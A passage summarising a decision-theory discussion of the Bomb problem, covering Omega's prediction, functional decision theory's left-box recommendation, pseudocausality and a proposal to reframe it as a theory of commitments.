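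*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* discusses a harder case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes and sees a live bomb in the left one. Omega puts a bomb there only if he predicts that the person would take the right box on seeing it, and he errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends the left box.

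This case satisfies pseudocausality because the person has some chance of seeing a bomb under either policy, so it cannot be set aside for breaking that condition. If taking the right box costs $100, the disambiguative agent also plans to take the left one.

Kosoy's first two steps nonetheless seem to apply. Suppose the person intends to take the left box and gives a one-in-a-billion chance to someone having planted the bomb without predicting anything. On seeing the bomb, they should consider this explanation a million billion times more likely than a mistake by Omega, and if they acted on that conclusion, they would take the right box. But someone who chose a plan in advance would still take the left box unless they valued their life at more than $100 billion. The tension between planning and learning therefore arises even at tiny positive probabilities, whereas pseudocausality excludes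 only problems that depend on a probability of exactly zero.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposes treating functional decision theory as a theory of which commitments to make, rather than as a rival to causal and evidential theory. On this view, a person could rationally commit in advance to taking the left box and still be irrational to take it after seeing the bomb. Opponents reply that it is too early to accept that people should force their future selves to be irrational, because a better account of rationality might make this unnecessary.
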